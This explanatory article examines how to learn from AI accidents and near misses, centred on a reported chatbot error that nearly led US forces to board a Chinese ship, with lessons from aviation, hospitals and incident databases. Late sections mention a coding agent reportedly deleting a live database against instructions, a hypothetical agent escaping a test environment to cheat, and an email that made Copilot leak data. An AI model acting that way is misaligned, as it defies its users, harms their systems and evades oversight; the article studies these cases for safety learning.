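# Learning from accidents and near misses in AI systems

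## What counts as an AI accident or near miss, and the two uses made of them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard worked. Aviation, nuclear power and health care have long monitored their incidents systematically, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits this practice with making those fields safer. AI has no comparable system. The public learns about AI incidents largely from news stories, companies' own disclosures and experiments. Some people want to learn from an incident how such systems fail, and others want it to prompt governments, companies or voters to act.

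### A Chinese ship, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept and board the ship. Shortly before the boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had written it with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

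*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an article on the shipping news site gCaptain, describes how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and answered that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which was circulated. The familiar format apparently made it look like conventional analysis. This second step probably mattered as much as the first, because readers would more easily doubt a chatbot's answer than the same claim in a standard report, which implies checks that nobody had made.

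All of this rests on four unnamed CNN sources, who did not all confirm the same details. In the passage of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four describe plans to intercept the ship. Two say that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source say that military aircraft were already in the air. The most widely repeated phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from one person. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to the AFP account in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).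 These later articles all repeat CNN's report, so together they amount to one piece of evidence.

If CNN's account is right, the case is a near miss. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that officials halted the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship continued its voyage. The severity of a near miss is always a guess about something that did not happen, and in this case the guesses differ widely. The Maritime Executive thought a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident with China, while CNN's source spoke of war.

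It is also uncertain whether luck or a safeguard stopped it. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive explains what sent officials back to the report so late. If a rule required them to check the sourcing before any boarding, a safeguard worked, though barely, but if someone just felt uneasy, the military was lucky. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. That makes it more likely that the military was saved by luck or by one person's diligence, neither of which it could rely on next time.

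### Incident, near miss and hazard

Most people in the field use definitions from two organisations, and the Chinese ship would be classified differently under each. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue run by a non-profit, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, adopted a stricter definition in 2024. It requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm of a listed kind: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls it a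 hazard.

The ship is therefore an incident for the AI Incident Database, because near harm is enough, but only a hazard for the OECD, because no boarding took place. A monthly chart of incidents would include the case if it used the first source but not if it used the second. The Maritime Executive calls the episode a misuse of resources, but the use of aircraft and boarding teams is a weak argument for counting it as an OECD incident, since wasted flying hours fit none of the listed harms very well. Because the AI Incident Database also accepts "alleged" events, it can enter a case that rests on four anonymous sources without first deciding whether they are right.

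The OECD's monitor, which like the AI Incident Database works from news reports, tracks incidents and hazards together, and that combined count includes the ship. Mengesha and colleagues describe the monitor's hazards as "potential dangers", which need not involve any event. A military command with no rule for checking chatbot output is a hazard even when every report is accurate. Every near miss is a hazard in the OECD's sense, but most hazards involve no near miss. The difference is large for anyone trying to learn from what happened, because a near miss leaves a sequence of steps to trace, and a standing danger may leave none.

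Legal definitions are even narrower. The European Union's AI Act requires certain companies to report a "serious incident", but Mengesha and colleagues object that the Act's definition of the term leaves out many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

Even with an agreed definition, a single entry in an incident database can represent a death, a test result or a company's statement about its whole user base. When the same researchers searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts among American users, or failed to discourage them, they found twelve full matches for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which testers had prompted the chatbots to give such answers, and three were composite accounts covering many people at once. With the composite accounts included, the estimated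 number of harmful conversations was between 10,014 and 110,025.

### Accident, misuse and malfunction

An accident is harm, or near harm, that nobody intended. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm on purpose. Schuler cites the AI company Anthropic, which said it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using its Claude models to compile targeting material on the US Navy, including a software pipeline to identify and track naval positions from public information. The danger in that case came from Claude doing what the actor asked. An ordinary malfunction is a wrong output with no prospect of serious harm, such as when a chatbot misidentifies a cargo and an analyst catches the mistake by checking the manifest.

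The Chinese ship incident began as an ordinary malfunction. Chatbots sometimes produce false statements as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. The same wrong answer would have been harmless if a ship-spotting hobbyist had received it, but it became dangerous because of the people it reached. Cases are generally hard to classify as "AI accidents" because several human decisions can separate the faulty output from the harm, and a person may reasonably blame any of those decisions instead.

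The Maritime Executive notes that companies adopting AI hold the human who delivers a piece of work accountable for it. On that view, the near miss was the analyst's error, and one might even call it misuse in the loose sense of careless use. The Pentagon's AI principles, as Schuler describes them, also make personnel responsible for judging what the systems produce. The label matters because it affects which remedy people want. Those who blame a careless analyst will want better training, those who blame a bad chatbot will want a different one, and those who blame a missing check will want a rule that forces may not move on the basis of a report until a second person has traced its claims to a source.

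A second military case, which did involve harm, is even less clear. In September 2026 three US senators cited press reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes what appears to be the same strike, in which the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. It is unclear whether anyone had begun an optional vetting process beforehand. If the data were outdated, the software may have worked as designed. Both incident definitions would count the strike because they require only that an AI system contributed, so a count of incidents does not show whether the AI failed.

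Newer systems called agents also make the distinction harder to draw. An agent is an AI model set up to take actions over many steps, such as running commands or using websites. It can do damage that no user asked for but that is not a simple mistake, because the model had the information to recognise that its developer or user did not want the action. Researchers call this misalignment and distinguish it from harm that a model causes without realising. Nothing in CNN's account suggests misalignment in the case of the ship, where the chatbot answered a question wrongly.

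### What a researcher wants, and what a legislator wants

A researcher who hears of the Chinese ship wants to know what failed, how often it fails and why.

The best evidence for the first of these would be the transcript, the record of one conversation or agent run, which here is the analyst's session with the chatbot. Some transcripts include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or between its actions. An investigator could use the transcript to tell whether the chatbot had misread a genuine document, invented the nuclear components, or followed a leading question from an analyst who already suspected nuclear components. Each of these faults has a different remedy. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive even names the chatbot.

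Frequency is harder to estimate, because one case provides almost no information about it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. They recommend defining the question in advance in a set form that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the ship, the question might be how many intelligence reports per year, among those that American analysts write with a chatbot and then circulate, set off an operation because of a false finding. The public record shows at least one such case, but not the total number of reports written this way and circulated. The remark by CNN's sources about earlier errors suggests that there were more cases, but not how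 many.

To explain why it happened, an investigator would use root-cause analysis, which traces a failure back past the last mistake to the conditions that produced it. The investigator would start with the wrong answer, then look at the analyst who did not catch it, the reporting format that made machine output look like any other product, and the organisation as a whole. By CNN's account, different units there use different AI systems and safety procedures, and no single standard exists for verifying what the systems produce. The investigator could go back further, to the strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched in January 2026 to make the military an "AI-first" force. Only the people involved could say how much that pressure for speed affected this particular analyst.

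Legislators and campaigners instead ask what the case shows the public and what should follow from it, and they can move fast. Within four days of CNN's story, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending, wrote to Hegseth and to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they cited both the ship and the Minab strike to argue more generally that the government had put the speed of AI adoption ahead of governing it. They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's directive on AI in national security. IANS added that the material the senators released did not independently establish either failure, and the senators wrote of a "potential" hallucination.

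That caution does not make the letter unreasonable. One credible case is enough to show that a chatbot's false output can reach a boarding team, and a legislator needs little more than that to support a verification rule. The case is much weaker support for claims about AI in general, which some coverage quickly turned to. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) discussed the ship alongside analysts' warnings of catastrophic miscalculation, which is a fair comparison. The AFP account in The Straits Times also mentioned a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could escape human control, and another employee there who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. A chatbot misidentifying a cargo is little evidence for or against those fears, but people who hold them may hope that such an event will serve as a "warning shot" that prompts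 action before something worse happens.

So researchers need reports to be detailed and candid, while legislators need them to be clear and public. The analyst knows the most about the Chinese ship and could say what they asked the chatbot, what looked convincing in the answer and which checks were skipped. But an analyst who expects to come up in a Senate hearing has good reason to say as little as possible. Yet the inquiry also began because of publicity. The near miss happened in the spring, and the public heard of it in September only because four people talked to reporters.

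The senators make both demands in their letter. They ask for inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the two cases and to find out whether other significant failures have gone undisclosed. They also ask for greater public disclosure of the findings. Readers of a report on those findings would learn the most from the passages about the classified intelligence in the chatbot's answer and the analyst's own account of the mistake, but the military would be least willing to publish those passages.

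## What other industries found about learning from near misses

American aviation faced the conflict between candour and blame in the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crash led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator, to set up a national scheme for reporting near misses, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

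### How the aviation scheme works

The FAA pays for the ASRS, but it asked NASA to run it because NASA neither investigates accidents nor enforces the rules. Reporting is voluntary, and people decide for themselves what is worth reporting. In February 2026 the scheme received 8,846 reports. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, general aviation pilots (mostly private flyers) 1,418, flight attendants 1,302 and air traffic controllers 266. The monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000, and NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

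A pilot who reports a mistake is often admitting to breaking a rule, and few would do so without protection. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using a report in disciplinary action unless it concerns a crime or an accident. An older edition of the scheme's official guidance, the FAA's *AC 00-46E*, also says that the FAA will not seek the reports from NASA, which collects them, and that confidentiality had not been breached in more than 34 years.

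If the FAA hears about the mistake some other way, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, as the magazine Rotor & Wing International explains. The law firm Shackelford lists the conditions: the violation must have been inadvertent, it must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown incompetence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. If someone reports an accident or a crime to the scheme, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the person's name on it. The analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship would probably have qualified for protection under rules like these.

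Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how the scheme handles each report, drawing partly on interviews with people who worked on it. Analysts, most of them retired pilots and controllers, first decide whether the report matters for safety and whether it describes something urgent. They sometimes call the reporter for more detail. They remove anything that could identify the person or the airline, code and store the event, then search the database for similar cases. After a crash, they also look for earlier near accidents in similar conditions.

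If a hazard needs correcting, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to fix it. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and 8 about air traffic control equipment or procedures. Since the scheme began, it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. Many of the remaining reports are still useful, because NASA puts the most informative ones in a public database and prints excerpts in a newsletter for pilots.

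The scheme cannot make anyone act on its findings. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. Tamuz recounts that the data did not reach the right people at the FAA, who took no corrective action until after several accidents. Because the scheme removes the airline's name, nobody can use the national database to find a problem peculiar to one airline. American Airlines set up its own confidential scheme with the pilots' union and the FAA, and that scheme could retrain pilots and rewrite unclear procedures directly.

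NASA credits the ASRS with contributing to several lasting changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. But it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the scheme has prevented, and flying became much safer over the same 50 years for many other reasons, such as better engines and training. The evidence that confidential reporting uncovers hazards is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many lives it has saved. Railways, fire services and hospitals have nonetheless copied the model, and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wants AI developers to do the same.

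### Why investigators stay away from blame

Organisations often use the same information to find out what went wrong and to discipline the people involved. Tamuz argues that this gives people a reason to keep quiet, even when nobody intends it to. The incentives get worse after a crash, because airlines and manufacturers may have to pay damages. Each party tries to blame another, which can obscure the actual causes.

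Aviation separates investigation from enforcement. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules. International aviation rules likewise make preventing further accidents the only purpose of an investigation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends the NTSB as a model for AI because it is independent of both the regulator and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. The NTSB's example shows that investigators can protect people from blame and still publish the lessons.

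Blame also seems to affect what pilots learn for themselves. In flight-simulator experiments, novice pilots who had to answer to supervisors for their performance were less likely to think about how they could have reduced the danger.

Some people use no-blame reporting schemes mainly to escape punishment. Tamuz found that certain pilots sent in terse summaries, apparently just to protect themselves from the FAA. Others wrote detailed accounts of dangers that involved no violation, so they gained nothing from the immunity. One reason they did so may be that pilots can die in the kinds of accidents their reports help prevent. Few people who build or use AI systems have as strong a personal motive, so a copy of the scheme for AI might attract fewer detailed, voluntary reports.

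### Learning from very few cases

Serious accidents in well-run industries are too rare to study with ordinary statistics. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can still learn from them. The first is to study each event in more detail. Investigators reconstruct it, ask people with different jobs what they saw, and consider several explanations instead of settling on the first. The second is to simulate experience by working out what else could have happened. Near misses are especially useful for this because changing one or two details would have made them accidents.

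Both strategies depend on interpretation, which is their main weakness. A group can agree on a convincing explanation of a single event and still be wrong, and it may have no second event to check it against. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) suggests studying ordinary work as well, since gradual changes show up there before anything goes wrong. Routine operations also provide far more cases than accidents do.

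Investigators can make the "what could have happened" step more exact by estimating how likely an accident was, given everything that had already gone wrong. The higher that probability, the closer the near miss. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes this approach for nuclear power and other critical industries. Suppose that a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail, and that each fails one time in ten. If one has failed, the chance that the other two also fail is 1 in 100. If two have failed, the chance that the third also fails is 1 in 10. The second event was therefore ten times closer to disaster, although neither caused any damage.

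The calculation works only if someone knows which safeguards exist and how often each one fails. Nuclear engineers have detailed models of both for their reactors. For the Chinese ship, nobody could quantify the chance that officials would fail to re-read the intelligence report.

### The claim of a fixed ratio

An older approach seemed to make such modelling unnecessary. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. According to Tamuz, engineers came to assume that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. If the ratio were fixed, a factory could forecast serious accidents by counting small ones, and prevent serious accidents by reducing small ones.

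Nobody has been able to check the accident records behind Heinrich's figures, and later disasters have contradicted his reasoning. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions. Slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a company can reduce its injury rate for years without making an explosion less likely.

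Any measured ratio also depends on what people report and how they grade it. At Ninewells Hospital in Scotland, staff reported 3,142 surgical incidents between 2004 and 2009 and put 81 of them in the most serious category, or about one in 39. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* found that 19 of the 81 did not meet the hospital's own criteria for that category. Taking those 19 out of the category changes the ratio to about one in 51.

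People who do not know the true ratio of near misses to accidents can misread a run of near misses in either direction. An article published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, compares the two mistakes to those of gamblers. Safety professionals tend to think an accident is "overdue" after many near misses, while others conclude that the next event will be a near miss too. Heinrich was right about a narrower class of cases, such as the two crews approaching Dulles. Both misunderstood the same clearance, and little besides chance explains why only one of them hit the mountain.

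### Why near misses can make people less careful

People often treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after the near miss and the success, but significantly different ratings after the failure. They judged the manager by the outcome, even when it was due to luck.

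In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that participants who knew about a near miss made riskier choices themselves than those who did not. Participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Surviving a danger can be evidence that it was smaller than it looked, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this reasoning did not account for the results. The results suggest that giving readers of safety reports the correct probability may not be enough to make them careful.

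The effect also appears among professional risk experts. A Newswise press release describes a 2011 study in which Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked experts and members of the public about flood insurance and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss were less willing to evacuate and bought less insurance than those who had not, and some bought none.

The description of a near miss can make people more or less cautious. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguished near misses that people see as disasters that did not happen from those they see as disasters that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". People who hear only that a storm missed their town tend to prepare less for the next one, but they are more likely to take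 precautions if the account draws attention to the harm the storm nearly caused.

These experiments measured choices in scenarios, and people may behave less predictably in real emergencies. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed the state. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm had only a minor influence on whether they evacuated again.

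Professional pilots have made the mistake seen in the experiments. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a Boeing 737 that overran a runway and stopped near a petrol station. Its pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". The approach had worked before, even though the runway was relatively short for a 737. Investigators concluded that the accident would probably not have happened on a longer runway. The earlier landings looked like evidence that the approach was safe, but the short runway had left little room for error.

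BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports research led by Peter Madsen on NASA's records. The agency was better at recognising near misses, and at using them to improve its operations, when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the projects. Madsen says talking about safety was not enough, because employees notice what their managers reward.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

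When an organisation misreads near misses for years, its standards can change without anyone deciding to change them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People come to accept a repeated departure from the rules because nothing bad has followed yet. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

The O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, had eroded on earlier flights. Engineers documented the damage openly, but as Barkett and colleagues retell the case, each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and the pressure to fly gradually reversed the burden of proof. Instead of engineers having to show that a launch was safe, anyone who wanted to stop one had to show that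 it was unsafe. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. Managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's 24 earlier successful flights were weak evidence that it was safe. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the vehicle, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been (24/25)²⁴, or about 38 per cent. The record was therefore compatible with a risk that no airline would accept. The eroded seals were much better evidence, because they showed which part was failing.

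Vaughan argued that the managers who approved the launch were experienced and believed it was safe, and that they had not knowingly risked the astronauts' lives. If she was right, punishing reckless individuals would not have prevented the accident, since nobody had been reckless by the organisation's own standards. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the division of work between departments keeps information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding anything.

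Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same way. When a model passes its safety tests and its release causes no disaster, companies take this as confirmation that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. The companies also write, carry out and enforce most of those tests themselves. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA nominally oversaw.

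The analogy is plausible, but it does not give the probability of an AI disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because they were well-documented failures, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. Tinsley writes that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, but that could be true even if only one near miss in a million led to a disaster.

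### Where reporting disappointed

Hospitals copied aviation's reporting schemes but got much less from them. Carl Macrae's *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) is the best-known statement of the complaint that hospitals collected many reports and learned little.

One problem is that staff do not report the most useful events. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, Hewitt and Chreim (2015) interviewed 40 practitioners at an Ontario hospital about safety problems that they could solve on the spot. Most usually fixed the problem and told nobody. They thought near misses were not worth reporting because the patient had not been harmed, and they saw each problem as a one-off. But staff on a single ward cannot tell whether a problem is a one-off, which is what collecting reports centrally is meant to show.

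*Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that a punitive culture was a major deterrent to reporting, along with heavy workloads and a lack of feedback. Hospitals had electronic reporting systems, but that did not give staff a reason to trust them.

The reports that do arrive are often poor. Staff at Ninewells Hospital had graded 81 incidents as most serious, and 31 of the reports on them lacked vital information. Among all 81, the most common subject was a staff shortage that had seriously compromised care, with 24 reports. A hospital can discover that it is short of staff without a sophisticated database, and better analysis of these reports would not have supplied more nurses.

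Even good information can fail to reach the person who made the mistake. Tamuz describes hospital pharmacists who carefully recorded the prescribing errors they caught by telephoning junior doctors, but the pharmacy never passed these records on to the doctors or the people who trained them. Nurses interviewed for *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* used the messaging app WeChat to warn one another about near misses. This kept colleagues alert but left no record that was easy to consult later.

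Aviation's scheme avoids some of these faults because experienced people read the reports, alerts go to an organisation that can act, and pilots see the results in a newsletter. The Boeing 757 case shows that it can still fail as the hospital schemes did, when people find a hazard but those who could remove it do not. An AI company or regulator that copied only the reporting form would probably have the same problems as the hospitals.

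### When the first failure cannot be undone

All these methods depend on an industry surviving its mistakes and being able to correct them. Tamuz notes that some accidents are too harmful for organisations to learn by the usual trial and error. If the first serious failure is irreversible, learning from it comes too late. Smaller failures can help an industry prepare only if they resemble the large one, and Texas City shows that they may not.

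Some failures also come from engineers' mistaken beliefs. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that certain accidents are unavoidable for this reason, and discusses Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large section of its roof in flight in 1988. Its designers expected the structure to stop any tear before it spread far, but many tiny cracks in the ageing aircraft joined up, and the structure did not stop the tear. People who share a mistaken belief may see nothing unusual in a warning sign.

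An industry can survive an accident and still learn from it too slowly to prevent the next one. In October 2018, a 737 MAX crashed after software acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed its nose down. Investigators had the wreckage, but a second 737 MAX crashed for the same reason five months later, in March 2019.

The best reply to the objection is that a small failure can expose weak safeguards against a catastrophe without resembling the catastrophe itself. The near miss at Dulles revealed a misleading clearance, and the incidents involving aircraft flying behind 757s showed that the prescribed distance was too short. If an AI agent gets onto the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, the isolation is weak, whether the agent was trying to cheat on a test or had misunderstood its task. Engineers can fix the weakness before they know why the agent got out.

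That reply holds only for safeguards that small failures test. In the earlier example, three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail at once one time in 1,000. If a single fault can disable all three, and occurs one time in 100, the true risk is at least ten times higher. Years of near misses in which one safeguard failed at a time would not reveal this higher risk. Backup layers can also hide the problem, because when the last one catches an error, people may not ask why the others missed it.

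Organisations have to imagine in advance the failures that near misses do not reveal. Barkett and colleagues recommend the "pre-mortem", in which a team, before releasing a system, writes out a plausible chain of decisions that would end in disaster. This can expose risks that everyone has silently accepted, but only if someone on the team can imagine them.

AI adds a further difficulty because the system under test keeps changing. Barkett and colleagues argue that each more capable generation needs its own evidence of safety, whatever happened with the previous one. Evidence of failure therefore carries over to new models better than evidence of safety does. If a weaker agent has escaped a test environment, a stronger one probably can too, but the stronger agent may also escape an environment that held the weaker one.

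## Counting incidents from news reports and shared transcripts

AI has no confidential reporting scheme like aviation's, so researchers who want many cases have had to collect public ones. They started with news stories and have more recently added conversations with AI systems that users post online. They have gathered thousands of records this way, but the totals are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many incidents never became public.

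### How a news story becomes a record

Anyone can submit a story to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and a human editor reviews it before it appears. Stories about the same event share one incident number. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed a copy of the database from March 2025 that held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Each incident record contains a title, a short description and the reports. It also lists the system's alleged developer, its deployer (whoever put it to use) and the people or groups it harmed.

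By 21 September 2026 the numbering had reached incident 1,697 and report 7,977. In one of the newest incidents, an AI program transcribing a medical appointment for Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, made up a claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and the claim went into her record. Other new entries were about old events. The same week, editors used an October 2022 news story to add the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had monitored his estranged wife with licence-plate cameras.

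The date an incident enters the database is therefore a poor guide to when it happened. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 incidents added between February and April 2026, many of them older events that editors had found by searching media in languages other than English. The next roundup by Atherton (2026) counted 148 between May and July, including a cluster from Kosovo and several involving autonomous vehicles. The editors' choice of what to read could explain the entire increase of more than a third in new entries between the two quarters.

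The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a mostly automated process for finding incidents in the news. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. The monitor selects the events tagged with AI-related terms, about 1,000 a day. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. For example, if two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard.

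A third model writes the record from the three articles from the highest-ranked outlets. The record includes a title and summary, the country and industry, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, and how autonomously the system acted. The software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and the model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

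This process is faster than human editing, but it can also count the same event more than once. The software gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. The software could count a fatal accident three times if the accident returned to the news at an inquest and again at a trial.

A 2026 copy of the OECD monitor's page listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's count is higher partly because it includes hazards and legal harms. One entry is a lawsuit in which Icecat, a Dutch data company, accuses OpenAI of training ChatGPT on its product database without permission. It is also unclear how many incidents and hazards the monitor records each day, because its methodology gives the figure as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

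Like the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) uses human editors and public sources. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, and it covers algorithms and automation that many people would not call AI. Editors label each case by risk, harm, sector, system and governance. In 2025, Richards and colleagues put its size in the hundreds of cases.

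The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and label each incident in a consistent format. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. It says that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of classified incidents at 1,600. These all come from the AI Incident Database, so adding them to that database's total would count the same events twice.

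### A registry for agents

General incident collections seldom record what an agent had permission to do or what prompted it to act. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a catalogue around those details. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, covering disclosures from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needed a source they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

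Each record states how the event became public, whether anyone suffered real harm, whether the agent itself acted, how independently it did so and what triggered it. Anything the source does not mention is marked as unknown. In one entry from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry classes this as real harm by a semi-autonomous agent because the agent issued several damaging commands without approval while working on a task from a user. In another entry, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

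The share of records that involve real harm depends partly on how many findings security researchers publish. Of the 487 records, 184 (38 per cent) involve real harm. These include 179 of the 202 records that describe attacks in the wild or failures with no attacker, but only 5 of the 285 security disclosures and research demonstrations. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, and still only 5 had involved harm, the overall share would have fallen to about 24 per cent without any agent becoming safer.

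Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have affected what they collected and how they labelled it. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review does not show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

### Who responds after harm

Critics have long objected that news stories contain too little technical detail for engineers to learn from. Richards and colleagues accept this and use the AI Incident Database to study what people did after the harm. They sorted all 962 incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then read the 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a response.

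The database's editors began tagging reports as responses in 2023, hoping that companies would publicly explain what had gone wrong and what they would change. The editors had tagged 163 reports, or 3.4 per cent of the total, but Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of these did not meet the database's own definition of a response. That left about five proactive statements from a developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. Another was a security firm's report on a robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn and improve but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

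Most of the other tagged reports contained reactions from victims, parents or legislators, or comments that companies gave to journalists. In those comments, the companies often blamed someone else. When a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves.

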